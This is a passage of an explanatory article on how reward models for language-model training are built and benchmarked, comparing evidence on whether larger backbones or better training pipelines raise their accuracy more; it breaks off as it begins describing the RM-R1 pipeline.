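# Reward-model accuracy: does a larger judge or a better training pipeline matter more?

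## What is reward-model accuracy, and how is it measured?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that grades a language model's responses in place of a human judge. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its grades are then used to train a language model on far more text than people could grade by hand. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) calls it a necessary but opaque tool behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

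The usual measure of a reward model's quality is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it picks the response that a reference label marks as better. Developers can try to raise accuracy by starting from a larger model or by improving how they train a model of the same size. The choice affects cost, since a larger reward model costs more each time it grades, while better training data is mostly a one-time expense.

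A *judge* is any model used to grade responses. A *reward model* is a judge trained for grading, and its grades can serve as the reward for training another model, the *policy*. The policy writes the responses, and training adjusts its weights so that its responses earn higher grades. A general chat model can also act as a judge if a user prompts it to grade. The usual alternative is a specialised judge, which developers have fine-tuned for grading and which tends to be much smaller.

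### One preference pair, three kinds of reward model

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one of them labelled as better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat. The first response correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", which makes it wrong.

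A *scalar reward model* reads a prompt and one response and returns a single number. Developers build one by taking an existing language model (the *backbone*) and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number. The reward model in the example, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47.

Those numbers have no unit. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons, turns the difference between two of them into a probability. If $r_c$ is the score of the response labelled as better (the "chosen" one) and $r_r$ the score of the other (the "rejected" one), then

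$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. In the example the gap is 0.01, which gives a probability of 50.25%, barely better than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues also had the model score a third response, which repeats the error about entanglement at greater length. The model gave it 4.66, which is 0.18 more than the correct response. The correct response therefore has a probability of only 45.5% against it, so the model ranks the longer wrong answer higher.

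Training uses the same formula. For each pair in the training data the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner:

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_r-r_c}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 for the one-word pair and 0.79 for the pair with the long wrong answer. If the correct response had scored 3 points higher than the wrong one, the probability would have been 95% and the loss only 0.05. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss, which means widening the score gaps in the labelled direction. Each pair's influence on the update is proportional to one minus the probability, so pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin hardly change the weights.

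Benchmark tables also include chat models that have no scoring layer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained policy implicitly defines one. Its score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, up to a constant that cancels when the two responses in a pair are compared. Benchmarks can therefore test DPO models in the same way as scalar reward models.

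A *generative reward model* writes its verdict as text. It usually receives the prompt, two responses labelled A and B, and instructions on what makes a response good, and it answers "A" or "B". It can also rate each response separately, say from 1 to 10, but coarse ratings often tie. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also applies the term to general chat models that have not been trained as judges; here those count as judges, not reward models. When a generative model compares two responses in one prompt, its verdict may depend on which response comes first, a weakness that scalar models don't have.

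A generative model that judges the cat pair immediately has to detect the one-word difference while producing a single letter. A *reasoning reward model* writes at length before giving a verdict. It might write that superposition concerns a system in several states at once, that entanglement concerns linked particles, and that the cat is alive and dead rather than linked to another cat, and then choose A. Developers often begin training such a model with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given outputs, here verdicts or reasoning that ends in verdicts. RM-R1 and J1 are two families of reasoning reward models.

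A judge of any form has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the judge grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that highly graded responses become more likely. In *best-of-N* sampling, which involves no training, the policy writes N responses to the same prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest grade.

### From verdicts to a percentage

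Accuracy comes from a simple count. For a test set $D$ of preference pairs,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\,r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\,\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and the bracket counts 1 if the chosen response scores higher and 0 if it does not. For a generative judge the bracket counts 1 if the written verdict names the right response. A judge that guesses at random scores 50%.

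Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. On the two comparisons above, URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the better response 0.01 higher in the first and 0.18 lower in the second, which gives it an accuracy of 50%. Its accuracy would be the same if the first gap were 5 points. This is one reason to be cautious about what accuracy predicts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that policies trained against reward models of similar accuracy can perform quite differently.

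Accuracy is also always agreement with some set of labels, so it means little until one knows who or what supplied them.

### Six tests

RewardBench, from March 2024, was the first widely used test of reward models. Lambert and colleagues assembled most of it from existing material. Its Chat section pairs responses from strong and weak models, or responses with very high and very low ratings. Chat Hard adds trick cases, in which the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different question. In Safety, the better response refuses a dangerous request but properly answers one that only sounds dangerous, such as a question about a video game that contains the word "kill". Reasoning pairs working code with buggy code, and correct solutions to math problems with faulty ones. The labels therefore come mostly from how each pair was made, with additional verification by humans.

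If a strong model wrote the good response and a weak model wrote the bad one, a judge can choose correctly by recognising the strong model's style. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses in roughly four-fifths of RM-Bench's pairs. The rest test whether a judge prefers a refusal to harmful text, and the harmful text came from a model without safety training. For chat questions, they induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own good answers, and human annotators checked that the good versions were accurate and the bad ones wrong. They checked code with unit tests and mathematics against known answers. Each response has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and bullet points. Comparing each good version with each bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers comparisons in which the good response has the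 more elaborate style, "normal" those in which the styles match, and "hard" those in which the bad response has the more elaborate style.

To make RMB broad, Zhou and colleagues collected real user prompts in 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and had 14 language models answer them. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then rated every response on a five-point scale. Two responses with different ratings could form a pair. Labels from a model are cheap, but they reflect that model's preferences, and a judge from the same family may score higher because it shares them. GPT-4o led the RMB table, although it is a strong judge elsewhere too.

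Pairwise comparisons also differ from how people use judges, so RMB adds lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and the judge passes only if it places the winner above every loser. Guessing succeeds less often on lists than on pairs. With two losers, a judge that assigns random scores passes a third of the time, and one that compares the winner with each loser separately and picks at random passes a quarter of the time. Both rates fall as lists get longer.

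*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which consists of two tests. The first uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages, and the accuracy figure excludes ties. The second uses five existing benchmarks with automatic checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. One model answers each question 32 times, the check sorts the answers into right and wrong, and the judge is given pairs with one of each. Frick and colleagues dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time, because a rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess after nonsensical reasoning.

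*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to harder material. It converts existing datasets in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs of responses, labelled for objective correctness, not taste. Judges see each pair twice, with the order swapped, to counter position bias. When the test appeared, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

RewardBench 2 is the successor that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built when the first version had become too easy. The judge has to find one correct response among four, so chance is 25%. About 70% of the prompts are human-written questions that had not appeared in public, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the test by accident. The labels have a different origin in each of the six domains:

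- In Factuality, two language models have to agree on whether a response is accurate.
- In Precise Instruction Following, a small program checks a constraint such as "answer without the letter u".
- In Math, a majority vote over sampled answers proposes the label and a person checks every item.
- In Safety, GPT-4o applies a written rubric and a person checks every item.
- In Focus, the wrong responses answer a deliberately altered version of the prompt.
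- In Ties, there are many right answers ("name a color of the rainbow"), and the authors checked them by hand.

Ties has its own scoring rule, so the 25% figure does not apply to it. A judge earns credit for ranking every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right answers.

| Test | Material | Chance score |
|---|---|---|
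| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs in the four main sections | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine pairings each | 50% |
| RMB | over 18,000 pairs, plus lists with one winner | 50% for pairs, a third or less for lists |
| PPE | 16,038 votes; right-versus-wrong pairs from 2,555 prompts | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | 25%, except in Ties |

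JudgeBench has 350 pairs, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). On a test that size, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% can score anywhere between about 55% and 65% by chance, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

### What an average hides

Most comparisons of judges report one number per test, which can hide poor accuracy on harder comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model that Liu and colleagues tested on RM-Bench in 2024, averaged 70.1%, but it scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer had the more attractive layout, and the model did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. On hard comparisons in mathematics, it scored 28.4%. A policy trained on such grades could learn to write well-formatted wrong answers.

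Judges with the same average can also have quite different strengths. In the RewardBench 2 table of Malik and colleagues, the chat model Claude Opus 4 and the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B both average 76.5%, but Claude leads by almost 9 points in Factuality and trails by about 7 in Safety. Both score only 41.9% in Precise Instruction Following. The average also depends on how the domains are weighted. RewardBench 2 uses a plain mean of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

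Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test. When the RewardBench paper came out, 18 of the 20 best open models on its list already scored above 90% in the Chat section, and later models scored above 90% overall. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their average scores on seven newer measures. The two were correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on the other tests sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

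A lead on RewardBench does not always carry over to other tests. In their results, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores six points higher than Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B on RewardBench (95.0% and 89.0%) and 10 points higher on RMB. But the two models score about the same on three other tests: RM-Bench (71.0% and 71.3%), the correctness half of PPE (63.9% and 64.1%), and JudgeBench, where they differ by less than a point.

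The gains may have failed to carry over because the top models were similar to one another. The Skywork team found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench derived directly or indirectly from the same base model or had highly similar training data. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 across 17 reward models they trained themselves, but less closely for models from other teams. They suspect that outside developers had optimised for the first version, knowingly or not. If so, RewardBench still separates poor reward models from decent ones but has lost most of its use for ranking the top models.

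On average, models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because the newer test requires the correct answer to beat three rivals instead of one. A judge that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons would beat all three rivals only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to be correlated, because a correct answer that the judge underrates loses to several rivals at once, so the format probably accounts for less than those 17 points. Percentages from different tests are therefore not directly comparable, and a score of 75% on RewardBench 2 may well reflect better judgement than 85% on RewardBench.

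### Disagreement among people as a limit

Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on these datasets at between 60 and 70%, because the human annotators disagreed so often and a reward model cannot match labels that contradict one another.

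Suppose a label matches the better response with probability $q$, and a judge picks the better response with probability $a$, independently of the labelling errors. The judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is $aq + (1-a)(1-q)$. If $q$ is 75%, a perfect judge scores 75%, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%. Label noise at this level lowers the maximum score and halves the differences between judges, which makes real progress harder to see.

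A reward model can agree with human labels more often than annotators agree with each other. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs and err independently at the same rate, each is right about 85% of the time, and a perfect judge would match either one at that rate. Some disagreement also comes from different preferences rather than error. If one reader wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, there may be no better response.

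To check how noisy the test labels are, Zhou and colleagues had three annotators compare 200 randomly sampled pairs from RMB and RewardBench. GPT-4's labels in RMB matched human choices on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. RewardBench's labels matched them on 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs. Reward models that score above 95% in RewardBench's Chat section therefore agree with its labels more often than people do on broadly similar pairs. These models may have partly learned how the test's builders made the pairs.

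Each Arena vote in PPE is one visitor's choice, which no second person checked. Frick and colleagues rely on the size of the sample, 16,038 votes, to largely cancel out individual quirks. This helps when measuring whether a judge ranks the 20 models in the data in the same order as the public does, which PPE also reports. It doesn't help when measuring accuracy vote by vote, because each odd vote still counts as a miss. The highest accuracy a judge could reach is uncertain, but it can't be much lower than 79.8%, the top score in the Skywork results, unless some test votes were in the training data.

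Tests that rest on correctness avoid most of this, but they cover only questions with a checkable answer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two figures per test for each of several current chat models. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, both figures exceed 80% on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o scored barely above chance in 2024. Both are close to 60% on Arena-Expert, which, judging by its name, is a set of votes from the Arena platform. Noisy labels are the most likely reason for at least part of that gap, though current judges may also be worse at predicting taste than at finding mistakes.

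### What "larger" means

"Scaling" a reward model can mean increasing any of three things. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights of the network, which ranges from 400 million in the smallest model on the original RewardBench to 340 billion in Nemotron-340B-Reward. The second is the amount of training data. The Skywork team, for example, gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. The third is computation at grading time, which increases when a judge reasons for longer or votes several times on the same pair. A judge with only 8 billion parameters can still use a lot of computation if it writes two thousand words before each verdict. Here, "size", "larger" and "scale" refer to parameters unless otherwise specified.

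The *training pipeline* is everything that turns a backbone into a reward model. It includes choosing preference pairs, checking and filtering their labels, choosing the training objective and ordering the stages. For scalar models, the objective is usually the Bradley-Terry loss. Two further methods are common for reasoning reward models. *Reasoning distillation* is supervised fine-tuning on judging traces written by a stronger model. *Rule-based reinforcement learning* lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards the model by a fixed rule, typically whether its verdict matches the label.

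A change in data can count as either scaling or a change of pipeline. Using ten times as many pairs of the same kind is scaling, while using the same number of pairs with better labels is a pipeline change, and many projects do both at once. Changing the backbone can also combine the two. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one from another family changes the pretraining data and later tuning as well as the size, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models from different backbones of about the same size differ noticeably in accuracy. Only comparisons that vary the size while keeping the family, data and objective fixed can isolate the effect of parameter count.

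## How much accuracy does a larger model add by itself?

In an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer, varying model size and the amount of training data separately. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, matching one doubling of model size would take roughly three times as much data, and a model ten times larger would gain about 6 points.

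Those figures come from a single task. In later experiments covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, a tenfold increase in size adds about 3 to 5 points on average if the training recipe stays the same. The gain varies widely by type of test, and on a few types the larger model does worse.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a much bigger experiment in *WorldPM*. They needed more preference pairs than paid annotators could supply, so they used StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote replies up or down. Each of their 15 million pairs consists of a question and two replies with different net votes. They counted the asker's acceptance of a reply as one more upvote.

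StackExchange was chosen after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. A 7B model (7 billion parameters) scored 76.7% on RMB when trained on pairs from StackExchange, compared with 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. Pairs from the mathematics board alone worked almost as well as pairs from the whole network, even on tests of general chat, so the model seems to learn something about good answers that doesn't depend on the topic.

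In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters as scalar reward models. They used the Bradley-Terry loss and the same learning rate and batch size for all three, and trained on each pair only once. They tracked the loss on 12 test sets during training, which shows the effects of model size and data together. In several cases the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by the same small percentage.

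The loss fell in this way at all three sizes on tests with planted flaws: RM-Bench's factual errors, the LLMBar pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, and OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected response reads well but is wrong or off-topic.

On questions with checkable answers, whether more data helped depended on the model's size. The 1.5B model improved on none of the six tests. The 7B model improved slightly on one coding test and on instruction following, but got worse on another coding test and on graduate-level science questions. Only the 72B model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, a term for abilities that appear only above a certain size. They tested only three sizes, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 7 and 72 billion parameters. They also compared learning rates only on the 7B model, so a better-tuned 1.5B model might have learned more.

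More training data did not improve results on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues tested models on votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's labels from RMB, and HelpSteer2, a dataset that trained annotators rated under written guidelines. As the training data grew, the test loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 7B and 72B models performed almost the same.

Loss can rise without accuracy falling. Suppose the labels in a test favour the better response in 75% of pairs, and two models always pick the better response, so both have an accuracy of 75%. If the first model gives its choices a probability of 75%, its average loss is 0.56. If the second gives them 95%, its average loss is 0.79, because the Bradley-Terry loss heavily penalises confident disagreement with a label. Long training could therefore raise the loss on noisy labels by making a model more confident, without making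 its choices worse.

### Does style explain the flat results?

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for why a better reward model may score no higher on tests of taste. Arena voters and GPT-4 tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses, which biases the labels. The reward models rely less on length and formatting as they grow and train for longer, so they share less of that bias.

Their training records support the second half of this explanation. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the held-out forum pairs in which the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter reply had won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second kept rising. The model first learned to prefer longer replies, which works for most pairs, and then learned the exceptions. Its choices correlated less with reply length as data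 and model size increased, but still more than the forum users' choices did.

To test the first half, they corrected the scores for style. For each test pair, let $D$ be the difference between the model's two scores, and let $Z$ be a list of four style differences: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The corrected difference is

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

where the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take whatever values best fit the labels in the test. If the labellers like long responses and the model doesn't care about length, $\beta$ supplies the missing preference, and what remains is a comparison of how well the models judge content.

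Correcting for style changed the results considerably for the Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and it made more difference for larger models and later checkpoints, as the explanation predicts. The uncorrected results had understated the benefit of size. After the correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on tests of taste, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind.

Style doesn't explain why more data failed to help, because the loss on these tests did not improve with further training even after the correction. Wang and colleagues leave this question open. Overconfidence can't be the whole answer either, because fitting $\alpha$ rescales the scores, which removes its effect. On HelpSteer2, the correction made little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with the labellers' in other ways. That is plausible, since people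 who vote on programming answers may want different things from people who chat with a language model.

In a further test using best-of-N sampling, each reward model chose among 256 responses to the same prompt, all written by one 7B chat model. The 72B model chose shorter responses than the 7B model did. Its choices scored clearly higher on Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark whose grader is told to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, whose grader is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective, its advantage was visible only after a correction for length.

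### From loss to accuracy

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on three existing preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000), and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). Some runs started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models and others from models already trained on the 15 million forum pairs. The paper reports each model's accuracy in 18 test categories, and the table gives the plain average of those scores, without the style correction.

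| Fine-tuning data | Starting model | 7B | 72B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | ordinary | 70.5% | 75.9% | 5.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | forum-trained | 75.8% | 79.6% | 3.8 |
| UltraFeedback | ordinary | 72.3% | 77.2% | 4.8 |
| UltraFeedback | forum-trained | 74.8% | 79.2% | 4.4 |
| RLHFlow | ordinary | 74.8% | 79.4% | 4.7 |
| RLHFlow | forum-trained | 77.2% | 79.8% | 2.6 |

Without forum training, the tenfold increase in size adds about 5 points of accuracy, or roughly 1.5 points per doubling, which is a little less than Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries. Forum training reduces the gain from size on every dataset. With HelpSteer2, a 7B model trained on the forum pairs did about as well as a 72B model that wasn't (75.8% and 75.9%), so more preference data can make up for a much smaller model, at least when the fine-tuning set is small. The most accurate model, a forum-trained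 72B model with the largest dataset, was less than half a point better than a 72B model with the same dataset but no forum training.

The gain from size also varies with the kind of test. The next table shows how many points the 72B model gained over the 7B model from an ordinary start, again as plain averages.

| Type of test | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste (3 categories) | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
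| Checkable answers (8) | +4.3 | +5.7 | +6.4 |
| Planted flaws (3) | +15.0 | +13.1 | +12.6 |
| Safety (4) | +3.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |

Much of the larger model's gain on planted flaws comes from being less swayed by style. With the RLHFlow data, the 7B model scored 57.0% on RM-Bench's factual errors and the 72B model scored 77.1%. The style correction raised these scores to 82.2% and 85.7%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to less than 4. Across all three tests with planted flaws, it reduces the average gain from 13–15 points to about 4. The correction isn't available in ordinary use, because it needs the test's own labels to learn that the longer response is often the wrong one. The smaller model is therefore still a weaker judge in practice, but this seems to be mostly because it is biased towards length and formatting and only partly because it fails to notice errors.

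On the general-knowledge questions in PPE, however, the same two models scored 67.6% and 78.5%, and the gap was still 11 points after the correction. A judge usually has to know the right answer to such a question to recognise a wrong one, and a larger model has learned more facts in pretraining.

### Four sizes on one recipe

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained scalar reward models of four sizes from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and tested them on RewardBench. They needed a reward model for training reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used 82,000 preference pairs, some from public datasets and some their own. For their own pairs, they had a weaker model answer the original prompt and a stronger model answer a slightly altered one, so that the rejected response was well written but off-topic.

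| Backbone | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 91.98% | 96.65% | 85.09% | 90.54% | 95.64% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B | 93.22% | 96.93% | 87.72% | 91.62% | 96.63% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | 93.56% | 96.37% | 89.04% | 91.76% | 97.09% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 72B | 95.15% | 98.60% | 89.69% | 93.92% | 98.40% |

The overall score rises at every step, by 3.2 points in total, or a little under 1 point per doubling. RewardBench leaves little room for improvement at this level, so the gain looks larger in error rates. The 7B model gets about 8% of comparisons wrong and the 72B model about 5%, a reduction of two-fifths. Moving from 14B to 32B adds only a third of a point, or roughly 10 of the test's 2,985 pairs, and accuracy in the Chat section falls slightly. Because the table has only one score per size, it supports an upward trend but is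 weak evidence of the trend's exact shape.

The Nvidia researchers also found that their smaller reward models weighted a response's style more heavily than its overall quality. This agrees with *WorldPM*, but both teams used Qwen2.5 models, so the pattern might not hold for other model families. Both teams also trained scalar reward models. The 2026 paper *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers judges that write their verdicts and reports that larger ones generally trained better policies.

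### An 8B and a 70B model from the Allen Institute

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models while building RewardBench 2, including models of different sizes from another family, Meta's Llama. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averages 72.8% on that benchmark, and the one built on the 70B version averages 76.1%.

Both models start from the same generation of Llama, use the Bradley-Terry loss and train on the same 270,000 pairs from the institute's Tülu 3 project and 80,000 from Skywork. They differ mainly in tuning. Malik and colleagues did most of their search for good settings on an 8B model and ran only the best combination on the 70B models. Since they report the best result for each backbone, the smaller models had more chances to do well, and the gap of 3.3 points may understate the benefit of size. The gap is also not much larger than the variation between runs, since two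 runs of the 8B model with the same listed settings scored 72.9% and 71.9%.

A second pair makes the result more convincing. Tülu 3 SFT is a chat model that the institute built from Llama 3.1 with its own supervised fine-tuning. With the same combined data, reward models based on it scored 68.2% at 8B and 72.2% at 70B. The two pairs agree on the direction of the change in every domain:

| Domain of RewardBench 2 | Llama Instruct, 8B to 70B | Tülu SFT, 8B to 70B |
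|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +7.0 | +7.5 |
| Precise Instruction Following | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| Math | +8.2 | +9.9 |
| Safety | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Focus | −4.2 | −11.1 |
| Ties | +11.9 | +22.5 |
| Average | +3.3 | +4.0 |

The gains in Factuality and Math are consistent with the idea that a larger backbone helps because it contains more knowledge. Much of the average difference comes from Ties, the smallest domain. Without it, the Llama pair would differ by about 1.5 points.

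The losses in Focus are harder to explain. Malik and colleagues built this domain with LLMBar's method, in which the rejected responses answer an altered prompt, and the larger models in *WorldPM* gained most on tests of that kind. The lighter tuning of the 70B models may be responsible. Performance in this domain depends largely on the Skywork pairs, since the 8B Tülu SFT model scored 93.7% in Focus when trained on those alone and 71.3% when trained on the Tülu pairs alone. With settings that suited an 8B model, the 70B models may have learned less from the Skywork pairs than they could have. If so, better tuning would recover the loss, but nobody has published that experiment for these models.

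### The backbone and the length of training

Malik and colleagues found larger differences among backbones of the same size than between their 8B and 70B models. With the combined data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9% when the backbone had no instruction tuning, 68.2% with the Tülu SFT version, and 72.8% with Meta's Instruct version. A backbone's developers can therefore add almost 8 points through later training without changing its size, more than twice the gain from 8B to 70B. The 8B reward model based on Llama Instruct scored slightly higher than the 70B one based on Tülu SFT (72.8% versus 72.2%).

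A reward model also inherits particular strengths from its backbone. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is good at mathematics for its size, and the reward model built on it scored 71.6% in Math, ahead of both 70B models.

A newer backbone can make a reward model less accurate. The Nvidia team replaced Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B with Qwen3-14B, which can either reason at length or answer directly. In direct mode, Qwen3-14B scored 91.72% on RewardBench, 1.5 points below the older model and slightly below Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B. In reasoning mode it scored 46.38%, worse than guessing. A score that low suggests a mismatch between the model and the training format more than poor judgement, and the team suspected that its preference data did not suit the reasoning mode. The Nemotron-Cascade team attributes the remaining gap to Qwen3's training, proposing that its developers had optimised it mainly for mathematics and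 code, at the expense of general human preferences.

The same team tried *WorldPM*'s 72B model as a starting point. It was ahead early in training, but the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct finished higher, at 95.15% against 94.08%. *WorldPM* reports a more favourable result, an average gain of 2 points for a 72B model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, a dataset of similar size. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and tests, and many of the gains in *WorldPM* came on tests other than RewardBench.

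Training for longer can matter as much as a larger model. Developers have usually stopped after one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues tried one, two and three epochs on the Tülu pairs, starting from the 8B Tülu SFT model:

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| 0.000003 | 60.0% | 63.5% | 61.9% |
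| 0.00002 | 55.6% | 52.9% | 49.8% |

At the middle learning rate, the second epoch added 3.5 points, about as much as the move from 8B to 70B. At the highest rate, each further epoch made the model worse. The benefit also depended on the data and backbone. A second epoch added only 1.1 points with the Skywork pairs, and 0.3 with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as the backbone. The Nvidia team found that one epoch worked best for its 72B model. Because the best number of epochs varies, two model sizes trained with the same setting may not both be at their best. Using a fixed recipe for both sizes removes differences in data and objective, but the recipe can still favour the model it was tuned on.

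### When the smaller model scores higher

Some published tables seem to show that size doesn't help, or even hurts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, compared many existing reward models on three tests and concluded that larger models often do worse than smaller ones. (Their own reasoning reward models improve with size.) Two pairs in their results stand out:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Published average |
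|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 73.9% |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2% | 68.3% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 77.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 67.3% | 60.2% | 73.8% |

The InternLM2 pair is the better comparison because both models come from one family, although a shared name doesn't guarantee identical training. The 20B model's three scores average 73.8%, not 73.6%, so it is only about 0.1 points behind the smaller model. It leads by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 1.2 on RM-Bench, and trails overall only because it is 4.2 points behind on RMB. *WorldPM* also found little or no benefit from size on RMB's GPT-4 labels. But a lack of benefit wouldn't explain a 4-point loss, so something specific to these two models probably contributed.

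The Skywork pair doesn't isolate size, because the 8B model is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 27B model on Google's Gemma 2. Given the differences Malik and colleagues found between backbones of equal size, the choice of family alone could account for a gap of this kind. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward averages 77.1% in the same comparison, slightly below Skywork's 8B model, but these two models differ in developer as well as backbone, which makes the effect of size even harder to isolate.

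Which Skywork model scores higher also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, the 27B model averages 75.8% and the 8B model 73.1%. The 27B model leads by almost 4 points in Factuality, almost 8 in Math and more than 8 in Ties, the same domains in which the Allen Institute's 70B models gained. Like those models, it trails in Focus and Precise Instruction Following.

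## What do reasoning distillation and rule-based reinforcement learning add?

Most of the reward models in the size comparisons output only a score. Reasoning reward models learn to write an assessment before giving a verdict, either by imitating a stronger model (reasoning distillation) or by being rewarded for correct verdicts (rule-based reinforcement learning). In the two studies below that tried each method alone, reinforcement learning added more accuracy. But part of that gain comes from training on labelled pairs, and a model trained to answer "A" or "B" without any reasoning gets much of it too.

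### The RM-R1 pipeline

Chen and colleagues trained the 32B version of RM-R1 from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They used about 72,000 preference pairs, two-thirds on reasoning questions such as mathematics and code, and the rest on chat and safety. Most came from a public collection by the Skywork team. Chen and colleagues dropped roughly 30% of that collection because the rejected responses contained a leftover formatting token that the accepted responses lacked, and a model could have learned to spot the token instead of judging the responses.

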